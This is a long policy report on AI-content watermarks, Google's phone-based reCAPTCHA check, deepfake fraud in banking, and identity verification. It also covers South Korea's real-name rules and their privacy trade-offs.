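Neither company lets the general public check text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers among those who can apply for access. The code permits this restriction for free-form text, according to Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law site. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no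 effective detector.

The companies have a reasonable case for caution. Suppose a university checks 1,000 short answers written by students and 50 written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI's detector performs as it did on psychology. It would flag about 40 of the ChatGPT answers and 10 of the students' own, so one flag in five would be wrong. If the university ran five companies' detectors, each with the same error rate, at least one would flag about 49 of the students' own answers.

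Marking AI-written text could cause harm even if nobody knows who wrote it. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns that people may treat a mark as proof of wrongdoing, while skilled users avoid suspicion by switching to a service or downloadable model that doesn't add one. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Watermarks Could Censor Content* argues that governments or platforms could use detectable marks to single out and suppress AI-written text, whatever its quality.

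### From a mark to a name

Some people fear that laws requiring marks on AI-made media will lead to laws requiring people to identify themselves, partly because marks are easy to evade. A careful forger can remove the mark or use a model that doesn't add one, so the law mostly catches people who are careless or honest. A government that wants better results then has a reason to pursue people who remove marks or make false declarations, and to do that it must identify them. It may not need a new law, because an investigator can read a file's unique identifier and ask the company for the matching account, which has a phone number or payment card attached.

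Even without an identifier, a timestamp in the mark can be enough to trace an image to a user, provided the company kept its logs. If an AI company makes 100 million images a day, or roughly 1,160 a second, a mark that records the time to the second narrows an image down to about a thousand requests. At a company that makes 5,000 a day, requests come an average of 17 seconds apart, so the time usually identifies a single user.

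OpenAI's text watermark detector reports only whether it found a mark, and Anthropic promises that nothing in its text watermark or key reveals the user. A company could make its watermark identify users by giving each account its own key, and readers would not notice the change. The detector would then have to try every key, which would produce many more false alarms. If the scores follow a bell curve and OpenAI's 80 percent figure is typical, identifying one account among 100 million with the same reliability would take roughly 1,000 tokens, or 750 words. By this rough estimate, a student essay or a newspaper column would be long enough.

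**The EU** neither requires a name in the mark nor firmly rules one out. WITNESS objected that the second draft of the code mentioned privacy in connection with watermarks and logging but not signed metadata, the method most companies would use. The final code encourages signatories to keep privacy-sensitive information out of that metadata. It allows exceptions where the information is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, subject to EU data protection law. The law firm PLMJ lists the system, provider, time, model version and type of operation among the optional details.

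Logging is the greater risk to anonymity. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), written by an independent expert, lists it among the ways to identify AI text. A provider that keeps copies of its output can match a passage later even if the watermark is gone. If it also records which account requested each passage, the same search can also identify the writer.

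California's law has the clearest barrier to identifying users. A provider's detection tool may show which system made a file, but it may not reveal *personal provenance data*, which includes device details that could reasonably be linked to a particular user. The provider also may not retain such data from files submitted for checking. These limits don't stop a company from recording which account received which identifier, or a court from asking for that record. The law also lets people identify themselves, because its definition of a digital signature covers a "user or entity" that vouches for a file.

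**India's** 2026 rules forbid AI services from letting users remove the marks. Services must also warn users that if they break the rules, the service may identify them to a victim where the law allows it. A 2021 rule requires large messaging services to be able to identify the first sender of a message when a court or the government orders it. That rule covers far more than synthetic media, so deepfakes can't have been the only motive for tracing people.

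**China** most directly allows marked media to be traced to a person, but its identity checks predate its labelling measures. Since January 2023, rules on AI-generated media have required services to verify their users' real identities, and general real-name rules are older. A content number can therefore link a file to an account and then to a legal identity. The labelling measures also let a user ask an AI service for output without a visible label, but the service must then keep a log of who received it for at least six months.

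## Device attestation: Google's phone check for websites

Marking laws can help an investigator trace a file to the account that made it. Websites face a problem before a visitor has posted or bought anything, because they often can't tell whether the visitor is a person or a program.

For most of the web's history, sites treated each network address as roughly one user. When that wasn't enough, they showed the visitor a *CAPTCHA*, a puzzle that was supposed to be easy for people and hard for software. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) summarises research showing that these puzzles now work badly. One program passes every challenge in version 2 of reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used CAPTCHA service, in no more attempts than a person needs. Researchers tested seven solving services and six AI agents and found puzzles broadly ineffective against them. Agents still fail some tests that require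 a realistic series of actions on a page, but solvers catch up with each new defence within months. The puzzles have also become harder for people.

AI isn't the only reason CAPTCHAs are unreliable. By 2010, companies were already selling human labour to solve them for as little as a dollar per thousand. A human solved each puzzle, but often on behalf of a program, so long before AI could recognise traffic lights in images, a correct answer was weak evidence that the visitor was human.

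Bots, programs that visit websites automatically, now make up more than half of web traffic. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts their share at 53 percent in 2025, up from 51 percent in 2024. Imperva sells protection against bots, but Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, also found that people made less than half of the page requests on its network, 47 percent in December 2025 and 42.6 percent in early June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive had predicted in March that bots would not overtake people until 2027, according to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds* (2026).

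Much of this traffic has nothing to do with fraud. PPC Land attributes 50.6 percent of "the total" to crawlers that collect training data for AI models and 10.7 percent to search crawlers. Together these exceed bots' 57.4 percent share of all requests, so they are probably percentages of bot requests only. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* (2026) reports that Imperva counted malicious bots as 40 percent of traffic, but harmful and legitimate bots are hard to tell apart because they use the same pages in the same ways.

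### How attestation works

A site that can't judge a visitor can check the visitor's device instead. Device attestation began in apps, where a bank might want to know that its app is running on an unmodified phone. A-SIT Plus' *Data Protection and Privacy in Mobile Attestation* describes the most direct method on Android.

1. The bank's server sends the app a fresh random number, *n*.
2. A security chip in the phone creates a new pair of keys and keeps the secret one to itself.
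3. The phone returns a certificate for the public key, *pk*. The certificate covers *(pk, n, f)*, where *f* is a list of facts, such as whether the phone started up with an approved operating system, when it last received a security update, and which app made the request. A chain of further certificates connects this one to a root that Android's makers publish.
4. The bank's server verifies the chain, confirms that *n* is the number it just sent, and decides whether the facts in *f* are good enough.

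A thief can't reuse an old certificate because it contains an old *n*. As with a signed photograph, a forger who wants to change *f* needs the secret signing key, which here is stored inside a genuine chip. The scheme fails if somebody extracts such a key, which has happened.

With this method Google has no record of individual checks, because the bank runs them on its own server and only occasionally downloads a list of cancelled keys. The bank also sets its own rules, so it can accept a modified version of Android.

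Most app makers hear more often about Google's simpler alternative, *Play Integrity*, announced in 2022 to replace an older service. The app sends Google the random number along with information about the app, the phone and the Google Play account signed in on it. Google's servers work out a verdict, such as "meets device integrity". The bank can accept or reject the verdict, but it can't see the evidence or change the criteria. Google could also record which phone and account used which app, and when. Apple's equivalent for apps, App Attest, falls between the two because Apple learns that a particular app asked for an attestation, but the bank evaluates the signed evidence itself.

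Companies often give reasons for these checks that have nothing to do with AI. In 2026 Volkswagen stopped supporting its car-control app on modified versions of Android because the app relies on "certified Android standards", according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026). The Android app for the EU's digital identity wallet also requires Play Integrity, and in February 2025 users asked its developers to drop the requirement.

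### The proposal Google withdrew

In 2023 Google's engineers proposed extending attestation to the web. Under *Web Environment Integrity*, a site could have asked a visitor's browser for a signed description of the computer and software it was running on, and turned the visitor away if it didn't like the answer. People could have refused to send the description. But EFF's *WEI?* objected that they would have lost the ability to send an altered one, which some people do to avoid tracking. (EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group.)

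The engineers said they only wanted to give websites what apps already had, but their critics thought apps were a poor model. EFF argued that sites would use the descriptions to shut out people who block ads, and that ad blockers are the main reason pop-up ads died out. Sites could also have refused visitors who use software that reformats pages for people with epilepsy or poor sight. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* lists the rival browser makers Mozilla and Brave among the other critics. Google shelved the proposal, as CyberInsider recounts.

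### A code to scan

On 22 April 2026 Google launched Cloud Fraud Defense, a security service that includes reCAPTCHA. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Google's product manager for the service, Zhen (2026), gave the rise of AI agents as the reason. These programs can now fill in forms and complete purchases on their own, which helps fraudsters as well as shoppers. The launch included a new test "to prove human presence".

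Suppose a woman is buying concert tickets on her laptop, and Google's software gives her a low score because her connection looks suspicious. She sees a QR code instead of a grid of pictures. She scans it with her phone, then presses "Confirm verification" and "Done". According to Google Cloud, the phone runs the check in its *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that ordinary apps can't reach. An iPhone does the same through a small app that opens without installation. If she is already browsing on her phone, she sees a button instead of the code.

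Google's reasons for moving the test to a second device are that automation and click farms (rooms of people paid to click) can both beat the old puzzles. Of the two, only automation involves AI. The check also has little to do with fake pictures or voices, although Zhen mentions AI-driven identity fraud among the threats. If this case supports the expectation that AI leads to verification, the reason is that software can now act like a customer, not that people have stopped believing what they see.

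Google seems to have been preparing before the launch. PiunikaWeb (2026) found that an archived copy of Google's support page from October 2025 already listed the phone requirements. Web Environment Integrity is even older, so AI agents may have given Google a better argument for something it already wanted to build.

Sites can write rules that exempt AI agents from the check if Google has verified their identity. Google Cloud's *Configure challenge policies* includes a sample rule that exempts an agent called "google-agent". A shop could therefore let Google's own AI buy a ticket without a challenge while asking the woman with the laptop for her phone. Agents that identify themselves are easier to hold responsible than anonymous ones, which is a sensible reason to exempt them. But the exemption gives Google, which makes agents too, a say in which ones count as verified.

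### Which phones pass

The check works on Android phones with a recent version of Google Play Services, the background software that Google supplies to phone makers who accept its licence terms. It also works on recent iPhones, although Google's pages give both iOS 15 and iOS 16 as the minimum version. People with older phones, or none, can't complete it.

The loudest complaints came from people who use Android without Google. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) warned that such phones would fail by default once a site showed the QR code. The best-known Google-free version of Android is GrapheneOS, which focuses on privacy. GrapheneOS's *reCAPTCHA Mobile Verification is bringing the Play Integrity API to desktops* was more careful, reporting that the check did work on its system if the owner installed Google Play as an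 ordinary app without special privileges.

That detail is evidence against a claim some critics have made. Kushnir (2026), who runs a competing CAPTCHA service, wrote that the phone must pass Play Integrity at a level no phone without Play Services can reach. GrapheneOS can't get Play Integrity's device verdict either, however securely the owner sets up the phone, so if it passes the QR check, Google must not yet require that verdict. GrapheneOS's developers worry that Google could start requiring it at any time, and would then control access from Windows and Linux computers too, since their owners would need an approved phone.

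GrapheneOS's developers also dispute that the exclusion is about security. They say Play Integrity accepts phones that have had no security updates for ten years, while rejecting a system they consider much safer. A-SIT Plus reports that the higher tiers of Play Integrity do require recent updates, so the complaint applies only to the basic tier. The developers' stronger argument is that Android's direct attestation method already lets a server recognise GrapheneOS and confirm that nobody has tampered with it, so Google could accept the system. They think Google excludes it because they haven't signed Google's licence, which among other things obliges phone makers to include Chrome.

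EFF called the phone check "every bit as bad" as Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 proposal that would have described the computer a person was browsing on. That overstates the problem in one respect, because the QR check examines her phone and can't tell a site whether her laptop blocks ads. But the new check may be worse in another respect, because a phone usually belongs to one person and travels with her.

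### What Google could record

Google supplies both the code on the website and the software on the phone for the QR check, so its servers could record which phone confirmed a visit to which site, and when. Many Android phones are signed in to a Google account with the owner's name on it. The site needs to receive only confirmation that the visitor passed the check.

Suppose a man runs a blog under an invented name and hides his network address with Tor, a network built for that purpose. Porcelli notes that sites challenge Tor users more than anyone else, so hiding his address makes him more likely to face a check. If the blog's host shows him a QR code and he scans it with his everyday phone, Google could connect the hidden session to the phone, and through the phone to him.

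Google may not keep such records. It says its processing protects privacy, but *Google Cloud Fraud Defense*, by another competitor, Friendly Captcha, notes that Google's public documents don't fully explain which signals it collects from the device, how long it keeps them, or whether they could identify the same person across sites. In April 2026 Google also changed its legal role and now handles reCAPTCHA data on behalf of websites, which are responsible for deciding how to use it, according to InfoQ's *Google Introduces Cloud Fraud Defense as Successor to reCAPTCHA* (2026). This restricts what Google may do with the data but doesn't prevent its servers from receiving it. It also makes thousands of site owners responsible for explaining a check they didn't design.

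### Since the launch

No law requires the phone check, and Google hasn't made it compulsory so far. A notice Google added to its support page calls the check "experimental" and offers the old picture and sound puzzles to anyone who can't complete it. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* list the QR code as a preview feature from 24 July 2026, and site owners have to email Google for access. Zhen reports that the wider service protects over 14 million domains, so the check could spread that far, but the number of sites using it is probably much smaller.

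The puzzle fallback undermines the security case for the QR code. If a program can press the "Visual" button and solve the puzzle, the QR code stops only programs that don't use that option. Google could treat visitors who choose a puzzle with more suspicion, but then people without an approved phone would face more obstacles.

In July 2026 Google also tested a challenge that asks visitors to wave at their webcam while software tracks 21 points on the hand. Google says it deletes the videos and never associates them with a person's identity. Testers reportedly fooled the system by feeding a stock picture of a waving person into a virtual camera (Android Authority, *Google wants you to prove you're human*, 2026). This challenge also falls back on puzzles.

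No regulator is publicly known to have acted against the phone check itself. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court dismissed Google's final appeal against a €4.1 billion fine over Android, but that case began eight years earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). In November GrapheneOS's developers accused Google of using its licence contracts to discourage phone makers from working with them. They want to take the matter to the US Department of Justice (Claessens, 2026, *GrapheneOS accuse Google de menacer les fabricants de smartphones*). So far this is only their accusation, and it concerns phone makers more than websites.

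### A genuine phone can work for a bot

A successful scan shows that an acceptable phone was available. Google's instructions don't require a fingerprint or face scan, so anyone holding the phone can complete the steps, as could a machine that presses the screen. Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection, describes *fraud farms* that use large numbers of cheap, authentic phones to get past basic security checks. A bot's owner could also send the QR code to a paid stranger, much as the CAPTCHA-solving businesses did with puzzles. Kushnir expects people to find ways round the check, though he sells a rival product.

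Google's more defensible claim is that the check makes large-scale fraud too expensive to be worthwhile, but that depends on how often one phone can pass. If a phone farm buys a used phone for $50 and scans once every 30 seconds for 100 days, the phone completes 288,000 checks. The hardware then costs about 17 cents per thousand checks, less than human CAPTCHA-solvers cost in 2010. If Google allowed each phone only 20 checks a day, the phone would complete 2,000 and the cost would rise to $25 per thousand. That price would probably deter a spammer opening millions of accounts, but it would hardly matter to a ticket tout who makes $100 on each sale.

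To enforce a limit like that, Google has to recognise a phone it has checked before. The simplest way is to keep a record of each phone's checks across all sites, which is what privacy groups fear. A check that kept no record of phones would be better for the man with the blog, but nearly useless against a phone farm.

Apple's system for the web avoids some of this conflict. When a site would otherwise show a puzzle, an Apple device can instead present a token through a protocol called Privacy Pass. Apple first confirms that the device is genuine. An issuer then signs the token without seeing it, so the issuer can't recognise it later or tell which site received it. The site verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and learns only that the token is valid. With these tokens, the companies involved can limit how many each device gets without learning which sites its owner visits.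 The site still sees the visitor's network address unless she hides it.

The tokens verify no more about the person than Google's check does. Porcelli points out that they attest only to the device, so the operator of a farm of genuine iPhones could collect them as easily as honest owners could. Blind tokens also protect people who rent out their phones, because nobody can trace a token back to them.

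GrapheneOS's developers object to Apple's tokens too. They recall that when Apple introduced the tokens, many people thought them harmless because few sites would turn away everyone without Apple hardware. Sites have less reason to hold back once Google's check covers certified Android phones as well. A site that accepts both companies' checks would turn away only a small minority of phone owners, and might decide it could do without them.

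## Deepfake fraud and identity checks in banking

Google's phone check shows a website only that somebody had an approved phone, but a bank needs a name. In 2002, American regulators issued the rule that makes banks identify new customers, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Innovative Technologies to Counter Illicit Finance Involving Digital Assets* (2026). It implements the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rule is compulsory, applies to everyone who opens an account, and requires banks to record legal identity, so American banking met all three conditions of the chain's last link long before criminals could generate a convincing face. Distrust of AI can't explain why banks check identity, but it may explain why they are changing how they do it.

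### Checking a customer by camera

Suppose a man opens a bank account from home. He photographs his driving licence, and the bank's software reads his name and date of birth, looks for the licence's security features and compares the details with official or commercial records. Then he records a short selfie video. One program compares his face with the photo on the licence. Another performs *liveness detection*, which tries to tell a living person from a photograph, a mask or a recording. Specialists call this process *remote identity proofing*.

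The check is weak because the applicant supplies both the licence image and the video. A match shows that the two faces look alike, but not that they belong to the person named on the licence. A criminal can put a generated face on an image of a licence, add a stolen name and number, and show the same face in the video. The faces then match, and the stolen details match the records because they are real.

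That leaves liveness detection, which originally had to catch people who held something up to the camera. In an *injection attack*, software feeds a made-up video into the bank's app as if it came from the camera, so there may be nothing in front of the lens. Testers reportedly beat Google's hand-waving challenge in much the same way. *Threats and Security Considerations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists defences including confirming that the video comes from a genuine camera, protecting the connection between phone and server, and searching incoming files for signs of forgery.

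The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports of suspicious activity from banks, warned in November 2024 that reports of suspected deepfakes had been increasing since 2023. It did not say how many cases there were. According to FinCEN (2024), criminals had opened accounts with identities that banks suspected were AI-made, then used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. Banks often noticed only when they reviewed the account-opening documents again. FinCEN suggested live audio or video checks, but added that an applicant with a fake document may claim repeated technical problems and ask to switch to another channel.

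### Fifteen transfers in Hong Kong

In the best-known deepfake fraud, early in 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with people who appeared to be its chief financial officer and other colleagues. He put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transactions, Fortune (2024) reported. The money went to five Hong Kong bank accounts, according to Dezeen, a design magazine. By the time police received a report on 29 January, the money, HK$200 million, was already gone, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported.

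The other people on the call had reassured the Arup employee because they looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. But fraudsters had faked them all, so several people agreeing was no better evidence than one. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told the World Economic Forum (2025) that copying a voice or video is "freely available to someone with very little technical skill".

A better check on Arup's identity would not have stopped the payments, because the account belonged to Arup and a genuine employee made the transfers. Stricter identity checks might have kept the fraudsters from using the five accounts that received the money, but only if they had opened those accounts under false names.

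McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reported a later case in which fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram, about four times what Arup lost.

### How much of the fraud is AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online fraud from the public, first included AI in its annual figures in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI that year, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld (2026). These made up about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

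The FBI can tag any type of complaint as "AI related", and the tag depends largely on what victims noticed. Victims may never mention AI if a perfect fake voice fooled them, or may blame it for an ordinary scam out of embarrassment. The FBI thinks its count may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

Investment scams, in which criminals persuade people to put money into something worthless, account for $632 million of the AI losses. That leaves $261 million for all other crimes combined. Even if all of it came from *business email compromise*, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect a company's payments, it would be less than 9 percent of that category's total losses. That category's total comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) and includes losses with or without AI.

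| Type of crime | Losses in 2023 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $4.57 billion | $8.65 billion | +89% |
| Business email compromise | $2.95 billion | $3.05 billion | +3% |
| Fake technical support | $0.92 billion | $2.13 billion | +131% |
| Government impersonation | $0.39 billion | $0.80 billion | +102% |
| Identity theft | $0.13 billion | $0.19 billion | +47% |

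Business email compromise, the category closest to the Arup fraud, hardly grew while deepfakes were getting much better. If faked executives had transformed corporate fraud by 2025, there should be some sign of it in these figures, although companies may not report such losses. Losses from investment scams grew by about $4.1 billion. Even if AI played no part in these scams in 2023, the AI-tagged losses would account for only about 15 percent of the increase.

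The FBI's figures are of little use for measuring fraud in account opening, because when a criminal opens an account under an invented name, there may be no member of the public who knows to complain. Banks report such cases to FinCEN. In its best-known figures, about 1.6 million reports from 2021, or 42 percent of all those filed by banks and other financial firms, concerned identity and covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. That is the value of the activity reported, not the amount stolen, so it is not a good comparison with the FBI's losses. Coin Center, which lobbies for cryptocurrency users, quotes NIST as putting the figure at up to $394 billion by 2023. Neither figure separates cases involving AI from those involving stolen passwords, borrowed documents or ordinary lying.

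### Signed licences instead of photographed ones

American officials increasingly want banks to accept *mobile driver's licences*, which are stored on a phone. The state signs each licence digitally, so a generated picture cannot imitate it.

When the state issues the licence, the phone creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one. Let *d* be the licence details, including the photo, and *pk* the phone's public key. The state signs both with its own secret key and sends the phone the signature, *s = Sign(d, pk)*. To open an account, the customer unlocks the licence with a PIN, fingerprint or face scan. The bank sends a fresh random number, and the phone signs it. The bank checks the state's signature on *d* and *pk*, then uses *pk* to check the phone's signature on the number. A criminal can generate a fake face but can't get the state's signature on it, and a copied licence fails the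 second check without the phone's secret key.

A fraudster could still deceive the state when applying for the licence, or trick the licence's owner into using it. In one of NIST's examples, a fraudster poses as a possible employer to get a job applicant's identity documents. The same pretext could persuade a victim to approve a request on her phone.

The official reasons for the change include both AI and older problems. NIST published the final version of its revised Digital Identity Guidelines in July 2025, after almost four years of work, so the revision began about a year before ChatGPT's release. NIST said the revision responded to the "changing digital landscape" since 2017. The first draft already considered mobile licences, as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) noted in comments to NIST. NIST added the section on injection attacks after the second public draft, according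 to the government technology news site FedScoop.

NIST introduced controls against deepfakes, but its discussion of threats does not treat AI as a separate type of threat. Its measures address attacks "that may be perpetrated or scaled by attackers with AI tools". This approach is sensible for a standard because a bank needs to reject a forged licence whether the criminal used AI or a good printer. It also means AI strengthened a revision that was already under way.

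The Treasury gives AI more weight. In a March 2026 report to Congress, it describes criminals using generated images to pass customer checks and argues that people with some kinds of digital credential are hard to impersonate even with AI. But when it calls new technology against identity fraud "an urgent need", it cites the $212 billion from 2021, the year before image generators such as Stable Diffusion reached the public. Congress had requested the report for another reason, in a 2025 law on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. The Treasury had helped lead international guidance on digital identity tools in 2020, and FinCEN and a bank regulator had held a contest for such tools in 2022.

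On 8 September 2026 FinCEN and four banking agencies followed up with *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Treatment of Verifiable Digital Credentials*. They confirmed that a bank may accept a mobile driver's licence, including from a customer who applies online, if it has the technology to read one. They did not mention AI in their answers. They wrote that the existing rule "neither requires nor prohibits" such credentials, and that they were not adding requirements. Pape (2026), in *Five agencies say banks may accept mobile driver's licenses*, asked whether banks can read these licences. Many banks run old computer systems that would be costly to upgrade, according to the Treasury, and smaller banks may struggle most.

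Congress has moved more slowly. The Treasury said it would explore legislation with Congress to fund digital identity tools, especially for small businesses and states, and to help outside companies issue credentials that banks can accept. *AI fraud accelerates US' shift toward cryptographic digital identity* (Kimery, 2026) lists Congress among the bodies advancing digital identity, and gives mass thefts of personal data as a cause alongside AI. Members of Congress had already introduced a similar bill in 2020, the Improving Digital Identity Act, which included grants for states to upgrade their licence systems.

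Bank checks are also changing for other reasons. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to the information banks collect about the owners of business customers. The changes concern the owners' immigration status and how often banks must collect the information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, says the proposal carries out an executive order called *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* and should reduce unnecessary regulation.

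### Who would be able to trace a customer

A bank already knows its customer's name, so she gives up little privacy by showing it a digitally signed licence. The licence might even protect her privacy, because if she unlocks it on her own phone, she need not send a selfie video to every bank she applies to. EPIC had urged NIST to move away from this kind of repeated remote collection of biometric data.

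The danger comes from reusing identity credentials, because a company that issues them could, depending on the design, see everywhere a customer uses one. A week after FinCEN's answers, Singal (2026), in *Proof’s VDC launch brings together banking regulation, reusable identity and AI agents*, reported that the company Proof had launched a credential that people can obtain once and show to many organisations. World, which verifies people by scanning their irises, also has a banking product.

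Some in the industry see traceability as an advantage, telling the Treasury that digital identity tools could leave audit trails that help the authorities connect a specific person with a crime. Others warned that these tools could create large stores of personal data that would attract thieves. The Treasury also mentions credentials with zero-knowledge proofs, which could limit what companies share with one another. These credentials can't hide a customer's name from her bank, because the rule requires the bank to know it.

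The signed licence is optional for now, which limits its protection, because criminals will choose a photographed licence and a selfie as long as a bank also accepts those. The bank gets the full benefit only if it stops accepting them, and then people without a suitable phone would have to visit a branch or go elsewhere. NIST requires services that follow its guidelines to handle exceptions, which protects these people, but fraudsters can exploit the exceptions by claiming to be one of them. The EU has gone further by requiring banks to accept its digital identity wallet by late 2027, though this does not oblige customers to use it.

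### Answers that need no new identity system

**Calling back** on a known number would probably have saved Arup most of the money it lost. The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the transfers with headquarters, after making all 15. He would probably have discovered it before the first one if he had called the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory. The method works because fraudsters who set up a fake video call don't control the numbers in the directory.

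Calling back can fail if a criminal has taken over the phone number, a fraud called *SIM swapping*, but that accounted for only $17 million of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. More likely, the employee doesn't call because he thinks he has just seen his boss. A company therefore needs to require the call for every large payment to a new account, however convincing the request. The evidence for calling back is a good argument and some telling cases, not a trial comparing companies with and without the rule.

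**Delaying payments** has similar support. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. Because the FBI had already arranged a freeze on that account over another fraud in March, the receiving bank contacted the sending bank, which found that the payment instructions were false and recalled the money. In August homebuyers lost $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers, and the full amount was still in the receiving account when the FBI asked the bank to freeze it.

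The FBI published these cases as examples of success, so they don't show how often the money has already gone. They do illustrate that a delay has to keep the money within reach until somebody notices the fraud. A one-day hold on Arup's first transfer to each new account might have been enough if the employee had raised the matter with headquarters within that day. The drawback is that honest people wait too, which matters to someone who must complete a house purchase on a fixed date.

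The March fraud that led to the Oregon recovery also shows a limit of identity checks. The receiving account belonged to a victim of another scam, whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Even a perfect check when the account was opened could have confirmed the customer's real name without stopping the fraud.

Rules on who bears fraud losses affect which checks banks find worth paying for. Suppose a bank's customers make a million payments a year to new recipients, and one in 10,000 is a fraud averaging $50,000, for total losses of $5 million. If a $2 call before each payment would halve the fraud, the calls would cost $2 million and prevent $2.5 million in losses. A bank that had to refund every victim in full would make the calls. A bank that had to cover half the losses would save only $1.25 million, so it would not, and a bank that covered none would have even less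 reason to.

In October 2024 Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule applies whether or not the fraudster used AI, so nobody has to prove that a voice was fake. It covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, so it would not have helped a firm the size of Arup. The rule's effect on fraud is hard to isolate because banks were changing their other defences at the same time.

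Making the receiving bank pay also gives it a reason to be stricter about who opens an account. Banks could therefore come to want a new identity system, though the rule doesn't require one, even if deepfakes never became a large share of fraud.

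## Real-name rules in South Korea and China

A *real-name rule* requires websites to tie accounts to legal identities, whether or not other users see the names. South Korea and China have applied such rules even to people who only wanted to post a comment. Both countries had them years before anyone could generate a convincing fake video, so deepfakes can't have been the reason. But the rules were in force long enough to show how identity checks change what people write and what happens to the data collected.

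### A registration number for every commenter

South Korea first applied real-name rules to elections. Rumours about candidates had spread widely online during the 2002 presidential race, and from 2005 only people who had verified their identity could comment on election forums, according to Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. Attention then turned to the abuse of private citizens. In 2005 a subway passenger photographed a young woman who refused to clean up after her dog, and posted the pictures online. Within days strangers had identified her and were asking for information about her parents.

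Legislators blamed anonymity for a run of such cases. Lee (2012) reported in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* that several celebrity suicides, which many people attributed to malicious comments, added to the pressure for a wider rule, and that both main political camps supported it. The rule was an odd response to the subway case, because the harm there came from strangers learning a woman's identity, and the rule made websites collect many more identities.

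The wider rule took effect in July 2007. It covered portals and video-sharing sites with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000, 35 websites in all. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users for every kind of site, which raised the number of covered sites from 37 to 153. A site that ignored an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $30,000.

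To comment on a news story, users usually typed in their name and *resident registration number*, which is the national identification number, and a credit rating agency compared them with its records. If they matched, the user could post under a nickname, and other readers never saw the real name. The rule also let sites check users by digital certificate, by fax or in person, but hardly anyone used those methods. The site had to keep a user's identity details until six months after the comment came down, so it could end up holding them permanently if the comment stayed up.

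The check confirmed that a name and a number belonged together, but not that the person typing them was their owner. Banks face the same weakness when an applicant photographs somebody else's licence. The check also shut out foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no number. Blogs, members-only sites and social networks were exempt because the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, regarded them as private spaces.

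Google refused to run real-name checks on YouTube in South Korea. In 2009 it instead disabled uploads and comments for users there, who restored them by changing the country in their settings, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012).

### Whether people became politer

Early results were poor. The government persuaded the two biggest portals, Naver and Daum, to start checking users' identities on 1 July 2007 as a trial. Kim (2007) reported in *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* that later that month, while the Taliban were holding 23 Koreans hostage, commenters wrote that the hostages deserved it or should be executed. The regulator's own study found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0 percent in 2008. The rule already applied for about half of 2007, so that comparison may understate its effect.

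Cho and Kim had better data. They collected about two million posts from a popular political forum where people wrote under nicknames, and counted the posts that contained any of 34 swear words. The share fell from 5.16 percent in the 60 days before the rule to 3.71 percent in the 60 days after. To allow for the time of year, they looked at the same months of 2006, when there was no rule, and found that the share had risen from 5.95 to 6.68 percent. Subtracting one change from the other gives

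(3.71 − 5.16) − (6.68 − 5.95) = −2.18,

or about 22 fewer posts with swearing in every thousand. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. It assumes that 2007 would otherwise have gone the way of 2006, which is a lot to ask of a political forum, where the mood depends on the news.

The estimate could be too low. If the forum, which Cho and Kim don't name, belonged to Naver or Daum, nearly four weeks of the "before" period already had checks. But other details make the result less impressive. More than half of the fall came from people who posted over fifteen times a month, so a few prolific swearers could account for much of it. Cho and Kim also followed 199 users who had sworn in the month before the rule, and 32 percent of them swore again in the month after, compared with 30 percent of similar users in 2006. Swearing on the forum fell a little, but there is little sign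 that the rule made the people who had been swearing stop.

Most large Korean sites had also been verifying people at sign-up for years, so existing members did not have to do anything new when the rule took effect. The forum probably already had their identities on record. If the rule changed their behaviour, it did so by reminding them that they could be traced, and a government can do that without collecting any information.

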